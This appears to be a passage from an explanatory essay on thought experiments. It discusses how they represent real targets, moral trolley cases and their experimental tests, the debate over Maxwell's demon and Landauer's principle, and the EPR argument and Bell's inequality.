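On steep slopes, the law of equal heights is nearly true of real balls. The error grows as the far side gets flatter. On the level track, Galileo needs the ball to roll forever, but a real ball stops, as his predecessors expected. So we can't apply both results to real balls just by saying that friction is small.

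### The four parts of a representation

Sartori, who equates external validity with accurate representation, takes his account of representation from the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, who call it DEKI after its four parts:

- **Denotation.** The imagined case stands for some target. Galileo's channel can stand for a swinging pendulum, for a skateboarder coasting on a two-sided ramp, or for all moving bodies.
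- **Exemplification.** The case has a certain property and serves to point it out. A tailor's swatch exemplifies the colour and weave of a cloth but not its size, although the swatch has a size too. Galileo's case exemplifies equal heights and endless motion on the level.
- **Keying-up.** A key translates the exemplified property into one that the target might have, much as the scale of a map turns centimetres into kilometres. For the skateboarder, "the same height" becomes "nearly the same height". For all moving bodies, "rolls for ever" becomes "would keep moving at a constant speed in a straight line if no force acted on it".
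- **Imputation.** Someone ascribes the translated property to the target.

The representation is accurate if the target has the translated property. Accuracy is therefore relative to a target and a set of properties, so it makes no sense to ask whether Galileo's case is externally valid in general. With the key "nearly the same height", the case is accurate about a steep ramp but not about a nearly flat one.

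On this account, an unrealistic set-up can represent its target accurately, because the target needs to have only the translated property and doesn't need to resemble the set-up. Sartori prefers this to theories based on similarity, which he thinks cannot explain how a thought experiment can represent a target and still get it wrong, as Lucretius's did with the universe. Unrealistic features can even help. In a real channel, slope and friction slow the ball at the same time, so we can't observe the effect of the slope alone. Galileo could work it out by imagining a channel without friction.

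The freedom to choose a key is also a weakness of the account. A key that turned "rolls for ever" into "rolls for a while and stops" would make Galileo's case accurate about every real ball and teach us nothing. Sartori says that a key should connect the properties systematically and not be completely ad hoc, but he gives no test. A sensible precaution is to fix the key before looking at the target, then check whether it also works for similar targets.

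Some thought experiments may have no target. Sartori suggests that Galileo's tied stones may only explore what Aristotle's theory implies, and so represent falling bodies the way a painting of a unicorn represents a unicorn. Brown thinks they show that the speed at which real bodies fall can't depend on any property that adds up when the bodies are joined. Sartori doesn't decide between these views. Brown's claim is compatible with Galileo's theory of 1590, in which speed depends on specific weight.

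### Newton's spheres and Mach's objection

Newton imagined two spheres joined by a cord to support a claim about real space, but the best-known objection concerns the imagined universe, which contains nothing else. If each sphere has a mass of one kilogram and the cord is two metres long, his mechanics gives a tension of about 10 newtons when the spheres turn once every two seconds, and none when they are at rest.

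Newton directed the case against relationists, who hold that space is nothing more than the spatial relations between material things. The spheres stay the same distance apart whether or not they turn, so a relationist finds no difference between the two situations that could explain the tension. Newton could explain it by saying that the turning spheres move relative to space itself.

Mach objected that Newton had no grounds for assuming the tension. This in effect accuses Newton of begging the question, because relationists deny that turning and resting differ physically in an empty universe. In Walton's terms, Newton and Mach disagree about the rules of the game. If we may apply Newton's mechanics to the spheres, the tension follows. But his mechanics already distinguishes turning from resting without reference to other bodies, so a relationist has good reason to reject it as a rule. Without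 that rule, we can't tell from the description whether the cord is taut.

Newton's defenders can point out how well his mechanics works for planets and spinning buckets. But that evidence comes from a universe full of other matter, and a relationist can suspect that his mechanics works only because that matter is there. Sartori doesn't take sides, but he is right to class this as a dispute about internal validity, because as long as people disagree about the tension, they have no agreed result to carry over to our universe.

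### Why the justification lies partly outside

Even with an agreed result and a sensible key, we still need some reason to believe that the target has the translated property. Sartori compares this with research on memory in mice. To find out whether a result also holds for humans, scientists need evidence that the original experiment can't provide, so they repeat it in other species, compare the brains of mice and people, and use genetic data to check their assumptions about how the species are related.

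The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes a case in which such information was missing. A programme in India taught mothers about nutrition, with very promising results for their children. When planners tried the programme in Bangladesh, it failed, because mothers there had less control over the food shopping and mothers-in-law had more. More careful measurements in India would not have revealed this difference.

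Thought experiments depend on outside knowledge in the same way. According to Sartori, we may apply Galileo's result to real motion because some of his assumptions have empirical support, experience shows that his idealisations work well for this purpose, and other evidence, such as the behaviour of pendulums, supports the same conclusion.

A sceptic may reply that the outside evidence then provides all the support for the conclusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls thought experiments "intuition pumps", stories that prompt an intuition, which then needs support from arguments and observations. Norton's view raises a similar worry, since he thinks anything a thought experiment teaches us about the world was already in its premises.

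Galileo's ball gives a fairly good answer to the sceptic. A pendulum rises almost to the height from which it was released, which supports the law of equal heights. But nobody in Galileo's time could watch a body move without resistance, and balls on real level tracks all stop, which seems to support the opposite of inertia. The thought experiment shows that if the law of equal heights holds at every slope, a ball on the level never stops, so observations of pendulums become evidence for inertia. Without this reasoning, people would have the same observations but no reason to think them relevant. As Sartori notes, scientists don't see everything that their assumptions imply, so someone could know every premise and still be surprised by the conclusion.

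Norton can accept all this, because arguments connect evidence to conclusions. Sartori advises him to split his argument in two. The first argument concerns the imagined case and may use false premises, such as that a ball is perfectly round. The second applies the result to the target and needs premises with empirical support. Norton might answer that he can get the same effect by starting his premises with "if there were no friction", which would leave little difference between the two views. But the sceptic's point does count against Brown, who thinks that a few thought experiments reveal a law of nature on their own.

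### Moral cases

The philosopher James Wilson applied the two kinds of validity to moral thought experiments in 2016 and considered external validity the harder problem. The trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, shows why someone might think so. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, says the bystander should pull the lever. A deontologist, who thinks some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, may say she should not.

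Suppose we agree that she should pull the lever. To apply this verdict to real choices, we need to know which features of the case it depends on. The case stipulates many things that real people rarely know, such as that the five will certainly die if she does nothing. Imagine a signalman who thinks that each of the five has an 85% chance of jumping clear, while the one person on the other track has no chance. On average, 0.75 people will die if he does nothing and one will die if he pulls the lever, so even someone who cares only about the number of deaths should not pull it.

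Another difficulty is that we can't measure whether an act is right the way physicists can measure how high a ball climbs. Sartori doubts whether moral thought experiments represent anything, and if they do, it is unclear what they represent. He therefore limits his account to scientific cases. He also complains that Wilson doesn't define either kind of validity precisely.

Psychologists use the same dilemmas to study how people behave, which they can observe. If answers to a hypothetical dilemma are externally valid for behavior, they should predict what people do when they face a similar choice in reality.

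### The staged dilemma with mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this at Ghent University. First, 208 students rated online, from 1 to 5, how morally appropriate the consequentialist option was in each of ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and faced the real dilemma. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. In fact, the machine gave no shocks. Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the set-up with the mice and said whether they would press the button.

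In the laboratory, 16% of the students let the shock go to the five mice, while 34% of those who only read about the situation said they would. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two groups behaved alike.

The researchers also asked whether the ratings from the questionnaire predicted the choice about the mice. Among the students who only read about the mice, each additional point on the scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to press (an odds ratio of 2.14). In the laboratory the odds ratio was only 1.35, which could easily have been chance. The Bayes factor was 5.61, meaning that the laboratory data were 5.61 times as probable if there was no link as under the alternative the researchers had specified. They concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. However, students whose ratings favoured the consequentialist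 option pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

The study's conclusion about prediction is less secure than it sounds. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, tested directly whether the link between ratings and choices differed between the two versions. This is the right comparison, because one result can reach statistical significance and another can miss it even when the two differ little. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this happened here. The laboratory result is compatible with a true odds ratio from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the other group. Although the laboratory group was more than twice as large, it gave hardly any more information about who refuses, because only about 31 students in it refused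 to press, compared with about 28 in the other group.

The timing also differed. The students who only read about the mice did so after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others had a week or two in between. People may try harder to be consistent with answers they have just given.

It is also unclear how real the dilemma felt. The students in the laboratory said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would follow. The researchers reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, averaging 5.34 on a 7-point scale, and that the results stayed the same without the twelve who had been completely certain there would be no shocks. The students therefore probably did not treat the choice as a game. Still, someone who thinks the shocks are probably fake has less reason to agonise over the decision than someone who is sure they are real.

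Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already compared hypothetical and real trolley problems in 2014 and 2015. They argued that hypothetical judgements probably have predictive power. Bialek and colleagues (2019) rejected the broader idea that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little about moral decisions.

### Later studies with people

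Later results support these critics. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and his colleagues replaced the mice with people who worked with the experimenters. Participants could let two of them receive a painful electric shock or direct it to a third person. This time, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

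*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used small monetary losses instead. Its 301 participants, who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, decided which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus, knowing that Dickinson would carry out some of the decisions. Their earlier answers predicted the new choices to a statistically significant degree. Losing a dollar is much less serious than a painful shock, so the study provides little evidence about choices under great pressure. But it is good evidence that hypothetical answers have some connection with conduct, though the connection seems weak.

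### Predicting conduct and justifying a verdict

We can't tell from these percentages whether pressing the button is right. If 84% of students press it, a deontologist can say that all of them acted wrongly. We also can't tell from the gap between 16% and 34% which group judged better. The real mice may have made the students see that five animals in pain are worse than one, or a 20-second timer may have pushed them into a choice they would have rejected on reflection, and the data fit both explanations.

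In the mouse study's questionnaire, students rated how *appropriate* it would be to sacrifice one for several, and people don't always do what they think appropriate. The ratings could therefore express what the students believed even if they were only weakly linked to the students' choices. A weak link would be a problem for a psychologist who wants to predict behaviour, but not for a philosopher who uses the trolley problem to test a principle, because the philosopher makes no prediction about what people will do.

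The experiments can still help the philosopher by showing what an imagined case leaves out. In the study with people, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain fairly. The trolley problem has no second round, so a verdict about it doesn't settle whether the same person may be sacrificed twice. One participant thought two people who suffer together at least have each other, whereas the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Such considerations don't necessarily matter morally just because people mention them. But anyone who applies the trolley verdict to a real choice between people with a shared history now has to argue that these considerations don't matter, or explain how they change the verdict.

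## Maxwell's demon: a dispute over a mechanism and its idealisations

### A being that sorts molecules

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts the molecules of a gas. Physicists have since drawn very different conclusions from this thought experiment, and some of its idealisations were harmless to Maxwell's conclusion but weaken the later ones.

The being seems to defeat the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. A body's entropy rises when heat enters it and falls when heat leaves, in each case by the amount of heat divided by the body's absolute temperature. Suppose a stove at 400 kelvin (127°C) gives 1,200 joules of heat to a room at 300 kelvin (27°C). The stove loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 4, so the total rises by 1. If the heat flowed from the room to the stove, the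 total would fall by 1, which would break the law. The law also implies that no machine can run in cycles and do nothing except turn heat into work, so a ship cannot power itself solely by taking heat from the sea.

Maxwell described the demon in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait, which *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2025) quotes at length, and published the idea in 1871. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a hole in it. The demon sees every molecule and opens or closes the hole with a massless slide. It lets a molecule pass from A to B only if it is slower than the average in B, and from B to A only if it is faster than the average in A. If each vessel starts with four molecules, with energies of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the demon lets the slowest out of A and the fastest out of B, the average energy rises from 4 to 5.5 in A and falls from 4 to 2.5 in B. Temperature depends on this average,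 so A gets hotter and B colder, although the demon has done no work.

Maxwell concluded only that the second law is statistical. It holds for people who have to treat molecules in bulk. He told Tait that we can't do what the demon does, "not being clever enough". The demon's massless slide and perfect eyesight don't affect this conclusion, because Maxwell never claimed that anyone could build such a device. In *The Worst Thought Experiment* (2018), Norton says that Maxwell saw no threat to the law.

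A statistical law allows exceptions, but they are extremely rare in large systems. Ten molecules moving freely in a box will all be in the left half in about one of every thousand observations, and a hundred molecules in about one of every 10³⁰.

### From exceptions to machines

In 1905 Einstein explained that microscopic particles in water jiggle because water molecules hit them from all sides and the blows don't quite cancel. Whenever such a particle rises, some of the water's heat becomes work. Norton calls this a microscopic violation of the second law. Ladyman and Robertson reject this description in *Landauer Defended* (2013). They think heat and work are properties of large bodies, and that an unlikely event doesn't violate a statistical law, just as a thousand heads in a row don't violate the law that a fair coin has even chances.

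Physicists could now see these small fluctuations, so they no longer needed Maxwell's demon to show that the second law was statistical. They began to ask whether a machine could accumulate the fluctuations to produce useful work.

Marian Smoluchowski examined many such machines in 1912 and 1914. The best known is the trapdoor mentioned earlier, which replaces the demon. A weak spring holds a light flap shut over the hole, and the flap opens in only one direction. Molecules from one side push it open and pass through, while molecules from the other side push it shut. Pressure should therefore build up on one side, and we could use it to do work.

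The machine fails because the trapdoor is as warm as the gas. A warm object jiggles with an average kinetic energy of kT/2 for each way it can move, where T is its temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A molecule's motion towards the door has the same average energy. So a door light enough for single molecules to open will also swing open by itself and let them back through.

After Smoluchowski's lecture in 1912, a listener named Kaufmann asked whether an intelligent being could succeed where a machine fails. Smoluchowski at first agreed that it could, then suggested that physics might constrain even such a being. By 1914 he thought it "very doubtful" that the being could succeed, because senses and muscles always use energy, but he admitted that people knew too little about living things to be certain.

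### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard returned to the intelligent being and gave it the simplest possible gas, a single molecule. His engine works as follows:

1. A chamber of volume V contains one molecule. A large store of heat, called a heat bath, keeps the chamber at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half. The entropy of a one-molecule gas varies with its volume as k ln V, so halving the volume lowers it by k ln 2, or about 0.69k.
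3. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in.
4. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight will rise when the partition moves into the empty half.
5. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the chamber. At volume v its average pressure is kT/v. Adding up the work as v grows from V/2 to V gives ∫(kT/v)dv = kT ln 2. The molecule passes this energy to the weight and gets it back from the heat bath.
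6. The demon removes the partition. The molecule again has the whole chamber, but the weight is higher and the bath has lost k ln 2 of entropy.

At 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is enough to lift a 10⁻¹⁵-kilogram bacterium by 0.3 micrometres. But the demon can repeat the cycle indefinitely, and over about 3 × 10²⁰ cycles it could lift an apple by a metre using only the warmth of the room.

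### Does measuring cost entropy, or forgetting?

Szilard thought that the third step, finding the molecule, creates entropy. If it creates k ln 2 on average, the demon gains nothing. However, he calculated this amount by assuming that the second law holds and working backwards. To avoid the circularity, he also described a specific way of measuring, but later commentators found it obscure and didn't use it. The mathematician John von Neumann repeated the result without it in 1932. The general claim, now called Szilard's principle, is that finding out which of n equally likely possibilities is true creates at least k ln n of entropy.

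Around 1950 the physicist Léon Brillouin gave a physical reason why the demon's measurement uses energy. To see the molecule, the demon must bounce a photon off it, and the photon needs enough energy to stand out from the heat radiation that fills the warm chamber. A photon of green light, for example, carries about 125 times as much energy as the engine gains in a cycle. Photons of longer wavelength carry less, but Brillouin calculated that any photon the demon could detect would still carry more energy than the engine gains.

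In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, traced the entropy increase to a different step, arguing that a computer has to create entropy when it erases data. His colleague Charles Bennett explains the reasoning in his 2003 article *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Erasure puts a memory into a standard state whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. But the laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into one, so the difference must survive outside the memory, usually as heat. Landauer's principle is that erasing a memory with n possible states creates at least k ln n of entropy in its surroundings.

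Bennett applied Landauer's principle to the demon in 1982. He argued that the demon can locate the molecule without increasing entropy. The measurement changes its memory from a standard state to "left" or "right". The memory must return to the standard state before the next cycle, and this reset adds k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings, exactly the amount the engine had removed.

Norton finds it suspicious that physicists replaced one explanation with the other without any new experiment. Von Neumann and Brillouin had been sure that measurement must increase entropy, and Bennett said they were wrong.

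### The idealisations that Norton rejects

Both explanations assume that every step except one can be done without turning work into heat, and Norton thinks this assumption is false. Physicists usually give the partition no mass and no friction, so that moving it takes no work. But the partition touches a warm gas, so it jiggles, like Smoluchowski's trapdoor. Its average energy is kT/2 however light it is, so a lighter partition must jiggle faster. At 300 kelvin, a partition with a mass of 10⁻²¹ kilograms jiggles at about 2 metres per second. One ten thousand times lighter jiggles at about 200 metres per second, and the speed grows without limit as the mass approaches zero. To move the partition into place and lock it there, the demon must overcome this motion, which turns work into heat.

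The demon has the same problem when it detects the molecule, attaches the weight, lets the gas expand and removes the partition. Norton has a general formula for the cost. If a step creates entropy ΔS, then

ΔS = k ln(P_fin/P_init),

where P_fin is the probability that the step has been completed and P_init is the probability that a fluctuation has returned the system to where it started. To make completion twenty times as likely as return, the step must create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. The 0.69k that physicists had argued about would only make completion twice as likely as return. With five such steps the demon creates 15k, more than twenty times what it gains. Even then, if each step fails independently, about one cycle in five goes wrong somewhere.

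Norton's most serious charge is that the analysis is inconsistent. The engine works only because the molecule moves at random, yet the analysis treats the partition, which is part of the same warm system, as perfectly still. Szilard mentioned the problem and suggested imagining a piston so heavy and fast that its jiggling would be negligible. Norton replies that such a piston is far from equilibrium, whereas a process that creates no entropy has to stay close to equilibrium.

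Norton blames two habits of people who read thought experiments for the set-up's acceptance by so many physicists. The first is letting the storyteller leave things out. When Einstein imagined a "being" pulling a chest through empty space, nobody asked what kind of being it was, and it didn't matter. Szilard's readers trusted him in the same way about the partition. The second habit is taking a single case as typical. Szilard's engine lowers entropy by k ln 2, and the demon has to choose between two possibilities, left and right. Because the 2 in the formula matches the number of possibilities, readers assume that a general theory connects entropy and information. Norton thinks there is no such theory, and he calls Szilard's engine the worst thought experiment he knows in science.

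That is too harsh on the engine itself, which is a very clear way to ask where the compensating entropy is produced. But his criticism of the assumption that the partition can be moved without producing entropy is strong, because the partition is subject to the same thermal motion as the molecule.

### Earman and Norton's dilemma

Even if all but one of the demon's steps could be done without creating entropy, information might not explain why the demon fails. In *Exorcist XIV*, Earman and Norton (1999) present the problem as a dilemma. They assume that the demon is a physical system and ask whether the gas and the demon together behave like ordinary thermal systems.

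If the second law applies to the demon and the gas together, the demon must fail whatever it does with information. A principle about measurement or erasure may help us picture the failure, but we don't need it. If the second law does not apply to them, we need a new law of nature to stop the demon. Anyone who proposes a law about information and entropy for this purpose must support it without assuming the second law. Earman and Norton found nobody who had done this.

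They add that some demons don't handle information in any natural sense. Smoluchowski's trapdoor keeps no records. In 1992 two physicists named Zhang described a force field that depends on the speed of particles and does the demon's work without any internal states that could store data. Liouville's theorem rules this field out of ordinary mechanics. Each possible state of the gas and the demon is a combination of positions and velocities. The theorem implies that as a set of these states changes according to the laws of motion, its volume in the space of possible states stays the same. A working demon would shrink this volume, because it would have to take almost any state of the gas to one of the far fewer states in which the gas is sorted, and then return to its own starting state. Norton thinks this short argument rules out every demon and makes the discussion of information unnecessary.

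Bennett considers the dilemma the best objection to his approach. He accepts that Landauer's principle is, in a sense, a consequence of the second law, but thinks it still explains something and is useful in teaching, particularly because it corrects the belief that every step of information processing must dissipate energy. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Norton replies that this belief is correct, because every step has to overcome fluctuations.

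Harvey Leff and Andrew Rex, who edited the standard collection of papers on the demon, point out that Landauer's principle has been derived without mentioning the second law. Norton (2005) replies that these derivations still assume ordinary thermal behaviour. Bennett's argument relies on the fact that the laws of motion don't merge states, which is close to Liouville's theorem. So Bennett and Norton largely agree about why a demon fails, but disagree about whether the word "information" adds anything to the explanation.

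### What the defenders answer

Bennett's best reply concerns a demon, described by Earman and Norton, that follows a program and seems to avoid erasure. Its memory starts at "left". If it finds the molecule on the right, it changes the memory to "right" and follows separate instructions for that case. When it finishes them, it knows its memory is set to "right", so it can switch it back to "left" without erasing unknown data. Bennett answers that both branches of the program return to the same first instruction. A demon at that instruction could have come from either branch, so two states have become one, and this merging releases as much heat as erasure. The reply succeeds against this demon because the merging is part of the program Earman and Norton wrote.

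Ladyman and three colleagues tried in 2007 to prove Landauer's principle by reductio. They argued that if information could be erased without dissipating heat, one could build a cycle that breaks the second law. Norton objected in 2011 that the operations allowed in their proof already break the law without such erasure. He argued that inserting the partition and letting the molecule push a piston is enough. If he is right, the contradiction comes from those operations, and the proof establishes nothing about erasure.

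Ladyman and Robertson reply that Norton has left out a part of the machine. The piston must come in from the empty side, so something has to record which side that is. The record must be separate from the molecule, just as a piece of paper with "destroy me" written on it needs someone to read and destroy it. Until the machine resets this record, it hasn't completed a cycle. They illustrate the point with a hundred chambers. If we know that the molecule is on the left in every chamber, we can get work from all of them. But if we have only just inserted the partitions, a piston that always enters from the right will be on the wrong side in about half.

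This answers the objection about the missing record, but not the one about fluctuations. Ladyman and Robertson say that their analysis is at least consistent because it ignores all fluctuations, and that a molecule crossing its chamber is normal behaviour for a one-molecule gas, not a fluctuation. But they admit that whether one may ignore fluctuations is still an open question. They suggest using a very heavy piston and letting the gas expand very slowly. A heavy piston jiggles more slowly, but its average thermal energy is still kT/2, and a very slow expansion gives it more time to wander.

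Myrvold avoids this difficulty by not assuming that any process is free. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, considers any fixed procedure that takes a memory from either of two distinct states to the same final state. He assumes that the heat bath starts in ordinary thermal equilibrium, with no correlation with the memory, and that nobody changes the procedure in response to what the memory contains. Let D₁ and D₂ be the average heat lost for good, the dissipation, from each starting state. Then

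e^(−D₁/kT) + e^(−D₂/kT) ≤ 1.

If both memory states take the same energy to erase, that energy must be at least kT ln 2. If the energies differ, one can be small only if the other is large. Myrvold illustrates this with a one-molecule memory and a movable partition. To erase the memory, we slide the partition until the left side takes up a chosen share of the chamber, remove the partition, and compress the gas into the left half. The table gives the minimum energies in units of kT, and its last column gives the average when the molecule starts on the left nine times out of ten.

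| Left side's share of the chamber | Cost if "left" | Cost if "right" | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |

The average is lowest when the partition matches the probabilities, and it then equals the information-theoretic value for such a memory. This bears on one of Norton's newer objections, made in *Too Good to Be True*, that Landauer's principle confuses two kinds of probability. The probabilities of thermal physics describe a system that moves between its states, whereas a memory must stay in one state, so its probabilities describe only our uncertainty. Norton says that when the two memory states have equal entropy, the published erasure procedures always produce k ln 2 of entropy, even when one state is more likely and the information-theoretic formula gives a lower figure.

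Myrvold's 90% procedure is a counterexample, at least in theory. Norton can still correctly say that the formula works only because someone has tuned the partition to the probabilities. He can also deny that anyone could slide a partition next to a single molecule with so little dissipation.

Norton has come closer to the defenders on one point. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he argues that erasure must produce entropy if it leaves the environment in the same state whatever the memory held. But he still thinks that most of the entropy produced in small devices comes from suppressing fluctuations.

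Other recent work returns to measurement. Kastner observes that in classical physics, a gas seems random only because we don't know the details, so a being that knew them could beat the second law. The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker think such a demon is possible. Kastner's *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that quantum randomness is real, not just a lack of knowledge, and that because of the uncertainty principle, measurement produces enough entropy to defeat the demon. On this view, no demon can have the perfect eyesight that was a harmless idealisation in Maxwell's letter. Szilard's demon is a harder test for the argument, because it needs to know only which half of the chamber the molecule is in.

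### Erasure in the laboratory

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) describes a one-bit memory that Antoine Bérut and colleagues built from a microscopic bead in water. A laser trap gave the bead two places to rest, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two places, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's movements to calculate the heat released. When they erased more slowly, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

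Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap*, found the same limit for erasure. They also tested similar manipulations that didn't merge the two states. These needed almost no work on average when done slowly, so merging the states makes a measurable difference to the work needed to move the bead.

According to Bérut and his colleagues, Landauer's principle "not only exorcizes Maxwell's demon" but also sets the basic limit for irreversible computing. Norton rejects their claim to have confirmed the principle. The experiments support this limit for a bead and the water around it. They don't show that erasure is what stops the demon, because the second law leads us to expect the same heat whether or not we describe the process in terms of information. They also leave out the energy the equipment uses. A one-milliwatt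 laser emits as much energy in a second as 3 × 10¹⁷ erasures release at the Landauer limit.

### Inside the chamber and in real devices

In *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin'…”* (2023), Myrvold and Norton agree that their results are compatible. This is because Norton counts the entropy created by everything involved, including whatever moves the partition, while Myrvold counts only what happens in the memory and the heat bath.

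This difference also decides whether Szilard's set-up is consistent. If the partition is a small warm object that nevertheless stays perfectly still, the set-up contradicts the thermal physics that makes the engine run, and Norton is right to reject it. If something outside the system moves the partition in a fixed way, the contradiction disappears. We can then work out, for example, that the gas does kT ln 2 of work and that resetting a two-state memory takes at least as much, provided the reset takes the same work from either state. The argument over whether the demon must dissipate energy when it measures or when it forgets is also about the imagined case, and the answer depends on which operations we have allowed it to perform without dissipation.

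To judge whether anyone could build a demon as a real device, we have to include whatever moves the partition. Norton's estimate of 3k for each step includes this, but he derived the figure from statistical physics, and the bead experiments did not test it because they measured only the heat from the bead. An engineer who claimed to have built a demon would have to measure the energy used by the whole apparatus, including the laser and the computer that controls it.

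## Why some thought experiments stay in dispute

Physicists disagree about whether the dispute over Maxwell's demon is over. *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* (Nurgalieva and Renner, 2021) credits the study of the demon with leading to Landauer's principle, whereas Norton thinks the principle does nothing to explain why the demon fails. The dispute persists partly because Szilard never said what moves the partition. But some disputes have lasted for generations even though everyone agrees about what would happen in the imagined case. The best known of these concern quantum mechanics.

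### Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published the argument that physicists call EPR after their initials. Two particles, A and B, have interacted and are now far apart. Quantum mechanics forbids either particle to have both an exact position and an exact momentum, but it allows the pair to have an exact distance and an exact total momentum. Suppose that B is exactly 10 kilometres to the right of A and that their momenta add up to zero. The argument then goes as follows:

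1. An experimenter who measures A's position can predict B's with certainty by adding 10 kilometres.
2. If she measures A's momentum instead, she can predict B's, which is equal and opposite.
3. Neither measurement disturbs B, because B is far away.
4. If someone can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing a particle, the particle really has that quantity.
5. So B really has both an exact position and an exact momentum.
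6. No quantum description of B contains both, so quantum mechanics is incomplete.

The experimenter never has to make both measurements on the same pair, so the EPR thought experiment is not another attempt to beat the uncertainty principle. Stacey (2018) complains in *Misreading EPR* that people have explained the argument incorrectly a surprising number of times.

The three physicists saw one way to avoid their conclusion, which was to say that B has a position only if the experimenter chooses to measure A's position, and a momentum only if she chooses to measure A's momentum. What is real about B would then depend on what she does 10 kilometres away, and they thought no reasonable definition of reality could permit this.

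Einstein felt that the paper's main point was hard to see, and he gave a simpler version in letters. Quantum mechanics describes a particle's state with a wave function. B gets one wave function if the experimenter measures A's position and a different one if she measures A's momentum. If B's real state is the same either way, two different wave functions describe one state, so neither can be the complete description. This version assumes separability, which means that particles far apart each have a real state of their own, and locality, which means that nothing done to one of them immediately changes the other. Anyone who accepts the predictions of quantum mechanics has to give up separability, locality or the completeness of the theory.

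Einstein gave up the assumption that quantum mechanics is complete. Bohr replied that the experimenter's choice doesn't physically disturb B, but does affect the conditions under which anyone can make predictions about B. Philosophers still argue over what he meant. Einstein and Bohr agreed about every result the experimenter would get, so for almost thirty years no measurement seemed able to settle their dispute.

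### Bell's limit

In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that locality limits how strongly distant measurements can agree. Experimenters mostly use a version of his result that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969. In this version, the two particles of each pair fly to separate laboratories. Each laboratory can make one of two measurements on its particle, and every measurement gives +1 or −1.

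Suppose that each particle carries a fixed answer to both measurements that its laboratory might make, and that nothing done in one laboratory affects the other. Call the answers in the first laboratory a and a′, and those in the second b and b′. For every pair, consider the quantity

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The whole quantity is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Random behaviour in the particles or the instruments doesn't raise this limit, because an average is never larger than the largest value in it.

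Quantum mechanics predicts a higher average for suitable pairs of photons. Each laboratory measures the photons' polarisation, the direction in which their electric field vibrates, by setting a filter at some angle. The average product of the two results is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. Suppose the first laboratory chooses between 0° and 45°, and the second between 22.5° and −22.5°. In three of the four combinations, the filters are 22.5° apart, so the average product is cos 45°, or about 0.71. In the fourth, they are 67.5° apart, so the average product is about −0.71. The formula subtracts this last term, which adds another 0.71 and brings the total to about 2.83.

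In 1982 Alain Aspect and his colleagues measured about 2.7. A defender of locality could still point to two loopholes. The detectors missed most of the photons, so those they caught might have been unrepresentative, and some unknown signal might have passed between the two sides. In 2015 a group in Delft closed both loopholes in one experiment. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and finished each pair of measurements before light could travel between them. The average for 245 pairs was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. A local theory of the kind that Bell excluded would produce a result at least this high by chance at most about 4% of the time. Groups in Vienna and Boulder then closed the loopholes with photons, and a local theory would be far less likely to produce their results by chance.

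These experiments defeat Einstein's hope of completing quantum mechanics while keeping locality, at least if every measurement has a single result and the laboratories choose their settings independently of the particles. They do not show that quantum mechanics is complete. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle always has an exact position and a wave guides its motion. Moving one particle can instantly influence another far away, so the theory violates locality and Bell's limit doesn't apply to it. Many-worlds theorists escape the limit by denying that a measurement has only one result, and Nurgalieva and Renner report that some versions of their view are local.

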